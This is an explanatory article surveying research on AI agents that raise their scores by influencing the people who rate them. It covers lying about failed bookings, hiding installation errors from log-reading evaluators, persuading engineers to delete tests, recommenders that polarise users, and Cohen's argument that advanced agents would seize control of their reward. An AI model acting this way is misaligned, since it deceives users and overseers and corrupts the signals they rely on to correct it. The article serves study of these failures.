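# Agents that steer people into corrupting the signals used to evaluate those agents

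## What does it mean to corrupt an evaluation through people?

Developers judge many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by a score that is easy to observe, such as the share of conversations that end in a thumbs-up, and train or select the systems to raise it. The score often comes from people, as when users rate a chatbot, paid workers compare two answers, or a clerk marks a complaint as resolved. A system can then raise its score either by doing its job better or by changing the people so that they rate, click or record something more favourable than its work deserves. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, have mostly treated this second route as one branch of a wider problem, in which systems score well without doing what their designers wanted.

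An *agent* is any system that chooses actions to raise a score, or that training selects for raising one. The *evaluation signal* is the observation that determines the score, such as a rating, a click, an approval, a survey answer, or a record. The *intended outcome* is what the designer wants the signal to track. For a travel assistant, the signal might be a thumbs-up, and the intended outcome might be a ticket the customer wanted.

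The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is used to train language models. People rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model until its outputs score highly on the second. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alignment of Language Agents* that this is attractive because people can evaluate tasks they could not demonstrate. But the reward model also learns from raters' mistakes, and can keep scoring the same behaviour too highly long after the raters have left. Companies can also train directly on their users' thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that interest in doing so is growing partly because the data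 is free.

### The path through a person

When an evaluation works as intended, the agent affects an outcome, the outcome affects a person, and the person produces the signal. For example, an assistant books a ticket, and the traveller sees the ticket and presses thumbs-up. An agent can therefore influence a person's feedback without corrupting the evaluation. *Tampering through people* means raising the score by causing people to produce or alter the evaluation signal so that it no longer tracks the intended outcome. In that case, the agent influences the person directly rather than through the outcome.

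*Direct tampering* also breaks the link between signal and outcome, but the agent alters the sensor, the scoring program or the data itself rather than influencing a person. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting this sort of behaviour, includes a more realistic case in which a model with access to both its own solution file and the test file replaces the checking function with one that always passes.

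Both kinds of tampering fall under *reward hacking*, which covers getting a high score in any unintended way. Ordinary reward hacking leaves the scoring process as the designer built it and exploits an existing flaw. If raters favour long answers, a model can win higher ratings by padding. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), a paper on simulated environments for studying tampering, gives an example that covers both ordinary reward hacking and tampering. An AI system manages an economy, and its score combines unemployment, inflation, output and other indicators. The indicators will leave out something important, and the system may sacrifice it to raise the score, which is ordinary reward hacking. The system may also tamper with the score by influencing survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. If it does this by persuading the statisticians,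 it is tampering through people.

### Four routes

What the agent changes about a person makes a difference to how long the damage lasts and to who could notice it.

The most familiar target is the evaluator's beliefs. For example, an assistant reports that it has booked a flight when the booking system returned an error, and the traveller, who cannot see the error, gives an approving rating. The rating is sincere but based on a false belief. The traveller would probably change it at the airport, but ratings may no longer be collected by then. Saying nothing about the error can have the same effect, and Kenton and colleagues deliberately count withholding a signal as a possible form of deception.

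An agent may instead change what the person wants. Kumar and colleagues describe an automated personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant need not say anything false, and the later ratings are sincere, so it is unclear what to compare them with. Kumar and colleagues compare the user's reported preferences with their idealised preferences before any manipulation, and treat the difference as the corruption. This modelling choice is debatable, since people also change their tastes for good reasons. A recommender system (software that selects the posts, videos or products a person sees) engages in *user tampering* when it uses its recommendations to shift users' interests towards ones that are easier to score well on.

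An agent can sometimes corrupt an evaluation just by getting someone with access to the record to close a complaint, edit a test or switch off a log. In a variation on the always-pass check, a coding agent that cannot edit the test file convinces an engineer that a failing test is obsolete and should be deleted. The engineer's beliefs change too, but correcting them later does not restore the test. An agent can also corrupt the record through people who, under pressure or for a favour, write down something other than what they think.

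An agent can also affect which people report. If dissatisfied users leave before the survey arrives, the average can be badly wrong even though every response is accurate, so this may be the hardest of the four to detect from the data alone. Kumar and colleagues mention a related possibility, in which an agent persuades the user not to trust the sources of feedback most likely to criticise it.

### A booking assistant

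A small example with hypothetical figures shows how much such conduct can be worth. An assistant handles requests for tickets and succeeds on 70% of them. Users give a thumbs-up after 90% of the successes, and after 20% of the failures that the assistant admits. Its score, the share of requests that end in a thumbs-up, is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

Now suppose that after each failure the assistant talks the user out of the request, and that 80% of those users then give a thumbs-up. The score becomes

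0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87.

Out of every 100 requests, 70 end with a ticket in either case. An assistant that admitted its failures would have to succeed on about 96% of requests to score 0.87, so the talking raises the score as much as eliminating six of every seven failures would.

The scenario comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained a language model on thumbs-up from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, the trained model sometimes claimed success and sometimes cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers call a user *gameable* if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. In the example, thumbs-up among users with failed requests rise from 20% to 80%, so at least 60% of those users are gameable if talking people out of their plans counts as harmful.

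The same arithmetic applies to the other routes. In the table, users who believe a false report of success react as they would to a true one, and the last row includes only users who leave a rating.

| What the assistant does after a failure | What changes | Score | Tickets per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | Nothing | 0.69 | 70 |
| Admits it, then gets half of the users who withheld a thumbs-up to give one | The record | 0.81 | 70 |
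| Talks the user out of the request | Wants, perhaps beliefs | 0.87 | 70 |
| Claims that the booking went through | Beliefs | 0.90 | 70 |
| Persuades the user not to leave a rating | Who reports | 0.90 | 70 |

A flawless assistant would score 0.90. Someone who looked only at the ratings could not tell the last two rows from a flawless assistant, but a count of tickets would show the difference. Such a count can serve as a *held-out measure*, which is a measure of the intended outcome that is not used in the agent's training and that the agent cannot influence.

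The second condition is easy to lose. Suppose the assistant spent months nudging travellers towards routes it books reliably, and its success rate rose to 95%. The score would be about 0.87 again, but this time the ticket count would rise too. We couldn't tell from any count of tickets whether these are the trips the travellers would otherwise have wanted to take.

### Car dealers and their surveys

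People have found most of these methods without help from AI. Carmakers survey buyers about the dealership and reward dealers according to the answers. In *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, Jones draws on 12 years of working in dealerships and reports that targets of 95% are common and that an 8 or a 9 out of 10 does a salesperson about as much good as a zero. He reports that the bonus at stake can exceed a third of a salesperson's earnings. So sales staff ask for tens, and some beg. TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007) describes dealers who offered an oil change, a tank of gas or a restaurant voucher to customers willing to fill in the form in the sales manager's office. These tactics target what customers write about the dealer rather than what they think of it.

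Other dealers influence which customers get to fill out a survey. Jones quotes a former sales manager with 20 years' experience who sometimes refused to sell a car to a really unhappy customer, because it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one.

FI Showroom's *Dealers Lose When Influencing Satisfaction Surveys* (2004) summarises a study by the market researchers J.D. Power of 97,000 new-vehicle buyers and their dealers' service departments. Only 6% of respondents said that someone had influenced them when they filled in a satisfaction survey. Among those who had received poor service, whose honest answers would have hurt the dealer most, 12% said the dealership had tried to influence them.

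Customers who reported coaching gave an average of 795 points out of 1,000, 72 points below the rest. This does not quite support J.D. Power's conclusion that coaching does not work, because if dealers coach more often after bad service, the coached customers already had more to complain about. The scores also appear to come from J.D. Power's own index, and scores on the carmakers' surveys, which decide the dealers' bonuses, may have moved differently. Coaching probably does backfire sometimes, since a fifth of the coached customers said it had lowered their satisfaction.

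Estimates of how common the practice is depend heavily on what one counts. In TrueDelta's survey, as reported by the marketing-research magazine Quirk's, 28% of buyers said the dealer had asked for perfect scores and a further 8% said the dealer had begged. The largest group, 36%, said the dealer had asked for a chance to fix any problems before the customer reported them. Quirk's observes that some people would call this manipulation and others good customer service. The request improves the intended outcome only if the dealer then fixes the problems, but it sounds the same when the dealer merely delays the complaint until the survey closes.

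Forging survey responses is direct tampering, unlike influencing the people who give them. Subaru sued a California dealership in 2015, and *Subaru Says Calif. Dealership Forged Customer Surveys* (Coe, 2015) reports the accusation that it had faked more than 200 surveys to escape the consequences of poor evaluations. Jalopnik's *Subaru Claims Dealership Falsified Customer Surveys To Avoid Termination* reports that the company alleged managers told employees to fill in the forms during their lunch breaks. If so, the dealership did not need to influence any customer.

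### Many names, and no requirement of intent

Researchers have not agreed on a name for tampering through people. Everitt and colleagues use *feedback tampering* for an agent's influence on the human feedback that trains or updates its reward function. Williams and colleagues prefer *feedback gaming*, which they define as winning positive ratings by methods that do not merit them, such as deception or flattery. They think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values, whereas their model exploited reactions that its simulated users already had. They concede that either term fits the mathematics.

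Kumar and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on the distinction. If the feedback that reaches the agent is identical, it makes no difference to the agent whether something has altered the judge or only the judge's individual verdicts. The difference does matter a good deal to the judge. Flattery is a borderline case. It exploits a weakness the rater already has, as ordinary reward hacking does, but it also acts on the rater to obtain a rating that the work did not earn.

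Newer work has not converged on terms or categories. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) adds the term "alignment tampering" for cases in which RLHF reinforces particular unwanted behaviours, such as brand promotion or political propaganda. *RH-Detect* reserves "reward tampering" for direct changes to the scoring mechanism and lists sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users to win approval, as a separate category. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts cases by what is exploited. It classes sycophancy as exploiting surface features of the output, manipulating a judge as attacking the evaluator, and rewriting tests as attacking the environment. An agent that talks an engineer into deleting a test could plausibly be attacking either the evaluator or the environment under this scheme.

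None of this requires the agent to intend to corrupt anything. Kenton and colleagues define deception by its function, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. An agent deceives a person when the person responds to its signal in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was true, but that thing is false. The benefit can be just a higher reward. A false statement that gains the agent nothing is an error rather than deception. Because the definition depends on benefit, investigators don't have to establish what, if anything, a language model intends. Their definition of manipulation works the same way, and they admit that it is broad enough to include jokes and plot twists.

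The agent also doesn't have to understand what it is doing. Everitt and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and training can produce this kind of competence because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, regardless of why. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to preserve the conditions under which feedback works. In one of their examples, an assistant magnifies its user's screen. The larger text may help the user, but it can also make parts of the feedback survey harder to notice. If users submit fewer complaints as a result, training will favour magnifying the screen, even if nothing in the system represents the survey.

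## Why would an agent gain by acting on its evaluator?

The assistant that magnifies its user's screen gains by doing so because of how its environment is set up. Researchers can therefore work out what an agent stands to gain from influencing a person if they know what its actions affect and what affects its score, even if they don't know much about the agent's inner workings.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Marcus Hutter with noting in 2005 that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the humans who provide it. Hutter said the same of any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) repeats the warning and adds that this form of reward hacking seems particularly difficult to avoid.

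### Paths to the score

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph that can be used to check such warnings. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for all other relevant variables. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides.

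Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its reward is the person's fitness, which depends on calories and physical activity. The program cannot observe activity, so it relies on a step count. It might score better if the person exercised more, but the diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to activity, so the program cannot affect how much the person exercises. The diagram could be missing an arrow, since people who eat very little may also move less. Adding it would give the program a possible reason to influence how much people exercise.

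The booking assistant from the earlier example makes two decisions, which booking to attempt and what to tell the traveller afterwards. The diamond is the rating. Between them are two circles, one for whether a ticket exists and one for the traveller's opinion of the service. A dotted arrow runs from the ticket to the message, because the assistant sees the booking system's reply before it writes. The solid arrows form two routes to the rating:

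booking attempt → ticket → opinion → rating

message → opinion → rating

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental goal* as an event that the agent can cause and that raises its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from a decision to a reward. The ticket and the traveller's opinion both lie on such a path. The weather in New York does not, because no decision affects it, even though it may affect the opinion. If an auditor keeps a separate count of tickets, the assistant's bookings affect the count, but the count doesn't affect the rating. Influencing the count therefore cannot be an instrumental goal unless someone starts to reward the assistant for it.

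A missing path proves that there is no instrumental goal, but an existing path doesn't prove that there is one, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. Suppose 20% of travellers gave a thumbs-up after a failed booking whatever the assistant told them. The diagram would be the same, but the assistant would gain nothing by trying to persuade them. Numbers such as the earlier jump from 20% to 80% are needed to show that it would gain.

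A proof that an incentive is absent also depends on an accurate diagram. If the diagram omits a real arrow, the proof applies to a different system. Honest and dishonest messages also share the arrow from message to opinion. An assistant that correctly explains how to get a refund uses the same path as one that invents a ticket, so an overseer cannot tell from the diagram which influence to object to.

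### Rocks and diamonds

To define tampering precisely, Everitt and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning. In that model, an agent acts at each time step, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function turns the state into a number. They add the possibility that the reward function itself changes. At time t,

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world, Θₜ (theta) is the current setting of the reward function, and Θ∗ is the setting the designer wants. The agent maximises the sum of its observed rewards. The next setting depends on the current setting, the state, the intended setting and the agent's action. Its dependence on the intended setting represents users' corrections. Because it also depends on the agent's action, the agent can raise its observed reward either by improving the state or by tampering with how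 the reward function scores it.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the reward function at first rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects the settings to +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Two other squares change the settings directly. Stepping on one flips the value of a diamond between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for a rock.

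Suppose the agent can push one diamond and two rocks into the goal area. Once they are all in place, the rewards at each time step are as follows.

| What the agent does | Value of a diamond | Value of a rock | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings in the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond setting, brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

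An agent that maximises observed reward makes both values positive and collects everything. Even without changing any setting, it doubles its score by avoiding the one person who would correct it.

Visiting the user in this grid always restores the right settings, so the example covers avoiding a person but not persuading one. One could easily add a square where the agent shows the user a misleading picture and the user then sets both values to +1. The last row of the table would not change, because the reward depends on the settings and not on who changed them.

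The last two rows count as tampering because of what the designer expected, not because of the physics of the grid. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with a reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the function to match the intended one. In the grid, those conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user or step on the control squares. A designer who relies on human ratings has to state similar conditions for people, but it is much harder to say which conversations with a rater would break them.

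### Where the person sits

The same framework sorts tampering by which part of the scoring process the agent influences. *Reward-function tampering* changes the function that turns information into a score. It includes feedback tampering, since human feedback can shape the function. *Input tampering* changes the information that reaches the function.

Everitt and colleagues show input tampering in a second grid. The agent and its reward function see only four squares at a time, and the reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It scores highest by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The idea goes back to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which gave the name "delusion box" to an arrangement that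 lets an agent alter its own inputs as it likes.

All of these can happen with or without a person in between.

| What the agent influences | Direct tampering | Tampering through people |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Rewriting the scoring code | Persuading an engineer to rewrite it |
| The feedback that trains the function | Forging an update from the manufacturer | Flattering the raters |
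| The function's inputs | Putting a picture in front of the camera | Telling an inspector that a failed job succeeded |

When a person scores an agent directly, that person acts as the reward function. Lying to them is then input tampering, and changing what they want is reward-function tampering. If their ratings also train a reward model, the same lie is feedback tampering too, and it can affect outputs the person never saw.

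An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has some reason not to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that fills its camera with fake diamonds can no longer see where it is going, which weakens the incentive to tamper. The incentive is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate observations, as is nearly always the case with human evaluators. An assistant that tells a traveller about a ticket that doesn't exist still has the booking system's error message, so it loses no information through the deception.

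This analysis assumes that the agent learns while acting in the same world that computes its rewards. In RLHF, developers often freeze the reward model before they train the agent against it. While the model stays frozen, the agent cannot influence the raters. It can do so again when developers collect new ratings of its outputs. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form, but leave the details to others.

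### Evaluators who see only the log

An agent can also gain from an evaluator's ignorance without saying anything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the evaluator uses the available evidence to form a belief about what happened, then prefers whichever run seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks.

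The *overestimation error* is how much better a run looks to the evaluator than it was, and the *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent's behaviour with the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's work looks better than the best behaviour would, and the average overestimation error is larger than it would be under that behaviour. In *overjustification*, the agent reduces the average underestimation error but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

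Their main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same evidence. If the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then an agent trained this way must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages. The evaluator reads a log, and when the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

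Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks that there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. Such a log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors looks worth

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5,

although it is really worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. The table compares this case with one in which success is rare and the evaluator is much more suspicious.

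| What the agent does | 50% success, 50% suspicion: really worth | Looks worth | 10% success, 90% suspicion: really worth | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the more trusting evaluator, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. An evaluator with suspicion above five in six (about 83%) would have prevented this. But when CUDA rarely installs, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and a very suspicious evaluator mistakes its honest silence for a cover-up. The highest-scoring agent then tries to install CUDA anyway, a bad bet, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is called overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points compared with stopping.

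There may be no level of trust that avoids both problems. In another of their examples, an agent can install NumPy, a numerical library for Python, and by default a successful installation leaves no message. The evaluator wants the agent to try this quietly. If installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator gives a silent log more than a 30% chance of meaning success, the agent scores best by not trying at all and taking credit for the silence. If the evaluator gives it a lower chance, the agent scores best by producing a long report that nobody wants, so the quiet installation is never the best-scoring choice.

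Lang and colleagues tested whether the training process could correct for what the evaluator failed to see. They used a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were available to the learning program. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the 50% case in the table. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs cannot show whether the evaluator values the two cases equally.

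The theorem assumes that the evaluator weighs the evidence consistently, so the result does not depend on gullibility. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic. They also leave out cases in which the agent tells the evaluator how things went, as the booking assistant does. The model may therefore understate the problem for assistants that write their own reports.

### Would a capable agent find the path?

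These models show which behaviour scores best, but an agent may never discover it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already written in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. The 2022 paper gives the assumptions needed to reach that conclusion. Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

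The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has observed so far. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera reads. The argument needs six premises.

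1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. Its available actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
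6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent would run a test, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would drop the distal model. If the other two premises also hold, the agent would then secure the camera against anyone who might interfere, using whatever resources helped. Cohen expects this to end in catastrophe, because people need some of those resources too.

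Cohen accepts that the premises can fail. A chess program has good reason to treat winning as the source of its reward, since the alternative requires it to model a computer on Earth that is simulating the game. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards may lose more reward by experimenting than it gains. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not explore in the way the argument requires, but doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident.

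One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. Repeating this kind of training might make the proximal model too complicated to be plausible, and Cohen thought this worth investigating.

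The box and camera example has no human evaluator, but it is simple to add one. Cohen mentions a person who types in how satisfied they are with the world. In the distal model, reward comes from the person's satisfaction, and in the proximal model, it comes from what they type. An easy test to tell the models apart would be to get the person to type a higher number without making them more satisfied.

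This version assumes much less than the original. Cohen argues that minor tampering would be a poor strategy, because people would notice and switch the agent off, so only a plan that removes their ability to interfere would secure the reward. That argument seems right for an agent that puts a sheet of paper in front of a camera, but much weaker for one that deceives, since an evaluator who believes a false report has no reason to switch anything off. The booking assistant raised its score just by talking to travellers, without any control over the world's resources. One can therefore doubt the premises about power and still expect capable agents to mislead their raters.

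### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Arguments of this kind assume that training an agent with reward produces an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner objects to this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if, besides collecting a lot of reward, it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward.

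Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. The training program uses reward to adjust a neural network, strengthening the computations that led to high-scoring actions. A network rewarded for getting pizza, for example, may end up pursuing pizza, or just acting in ways that used to lead to it. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea compared this view of training to breeding from the best performer in a litter of dogs, which doesn't require the dogs to want a treat or know that anyone is selecting them.

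If Turner is right, a booking assistant trained on ratings might learn to talk travellers out of difficult trips without aiming for high ratings, and it might leave the ratings database alone even if it had access. Turner's objection therefore gives reason to think an agent is less likely to jump to a form of tampering that training never rewarded, but training can still strengthen tampering that the agent has already tried.

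Much of the reply concerns which agents the essay covers. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that it addresses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it received and do not require the agent to predict consequences. Other agents use a model of the world to predict the reward from each possible action, and choose partly on that basis. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer known as gwern made this kind of objection, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post calls for proofs or experiments to show how broad that range is.

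In the interview, Cohen replies by pointing to tasks where an agent must discover its goal as it goes. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with anything it observes. Similarly, a chatbot that learns to aim for the words "perfect, that's great" can try to get those words without doing good work. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without in some sense trying to.

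Human evolution seems to count against this, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program with a model of the world could simulate such situations in advance and correct behaviour that would score badly in them.

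Turner and Cohen disagree partly about wording. Turner would say a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say it is firmly convinced that reward comes from winning, but both would predict the same moves. They also disagree about whether training usually produces an agent with that degree of commitment to its task. The answer probably depends on the training method and the task, so it is hard to defend a general verdict for either side.

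### Planned and selected influence

An agent *plans* to influence its evaluator if it predicts how a person will respond and chooses an action because it expects a higher score. Influence is *selected* if the agent happens to influence people, its score rises, and training makes the behaviour more common. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams apply to both cases, since they show what would raise the score and assume little about how an agent comes to do it.

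Selection can only reinforce behaviour that turns up by chance during training. A language model that has learned from human writing already produces reassurance, excuses and flattery, which can mislead a rater. It is much less likely to stumble on the exact sequence of commands that rewrites a scoring program. Misleading a rater is therefore the form of tampering that depends least on whether Cohen or Turner is right.

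Testing should still distinguish planned influence from selected influence, though a single deceptive answer is not enough to do so. An agent that plans can raise its score by a method nobody has ever rewarded, and it has no reason to flatter people once it knows their ratings no longer count. A selected habit is more likely to continue after the ratings stop, and to fail when the people or the task change.

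An agent can also know what an evaluator will accept without taking advantage of it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies language models on coding tasks and scores their written reasoning separately for whether they assess if their solution is correct and whether they predict what the test will accept. Training on instructions and human feedback appears to improve the models' understanding of the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly keeps them from using that understanding for reward hacking. A model that has never cheated may therefore already know much of what it would need to cheat.

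## Do recommender systems change users to make them easier to score on?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes that recommender systems already change their users in ways that raise the systems' scores. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) said that systems trained to maximise clicks learn to manipulate people, over a long period, into becoming more predictable. People with extreme views and tastes are probably easier to predict, so he expects polarisation to increase even if the algorithm is politically neutral. He made a similar argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that the way to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable".

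Russell based this on theory, simulations and common sense, and told the senators that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible. Researchers have since run several without the companies' help. To support the whole claim, they would need to show that recommendations change users, that the change raises the system's score, and that training favours those recommendations because of the gain. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For example, a system that shows extreme posts because people click on them immediately could make people more extreme, but it would show the same posts if nobody's views changed.

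*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes. It doubts that current systems do, because making people more predictable is hard and the benefit might be tiny compared with that of showing them what they already want to click on. The post also points out that someone who discovers a new video channel and keeps watching it may have gained information rather than a new preference.

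### How the loop works

A platform such as X (formerly Twitter) receives around 400 million posts a day, and a user reads a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the platform wants to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that this goal is too vague to determine which post to show next. Platforms therefore predict reactions they can measure, such as clicks and replies, and rank posts by those predictions. Users' actual reactions then become training data for the next predictions.

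Suppose someone clicks on a video about marathons out of curiosity. The system recommends more running videos, the person becomes interested in running and clicks on more of them, and the system learns to recommend even more. The recommendations have changed the person's interests, although the system only predicted the next click. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models a loop of this kind, in which personalised rankings that reward engagement can make an audience more polarised.

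A system that plans ahead could also use the loop by recommending something that gets few clicks today because it will make the person click more next week.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply causal influence diagrams to this possibility. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the recommender cannot observe. Recommendations can affect those interests, and the interests affect later clicks:

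recommendation → interests → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to influence users' interests. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on those interests. The second definition is precise but hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can train a system on real people whose interests never respond to what they see.

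In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. It trains on five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
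| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation draws on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way.

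Whether this makes steering worthwhile depends on the size of the factor. Take a fixed factor of 1.1 as an illustration. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing articles produces 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first produces only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but raises the chance of a click on each remaining article to the maximum:

7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks.

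With a factor of 1.02, however, showing the first right-wing article would lose 0.30 clicks and gain only about 0.23 over the rest of the session. Later ones would be even less worthwhile, so the recommender would get the most clicks by showing only left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which helped it identify their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for a quarter of the session, although these got few clicks, and mostly left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarisation rule did not affect centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked. It used the same strategy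 on new users with different starting preferences.

The researchers built the effect into the simulation, so this shows only that a standard learning method can find a way to raise its score by changing users if one exists. It doesn't show that one exists on a real platform.

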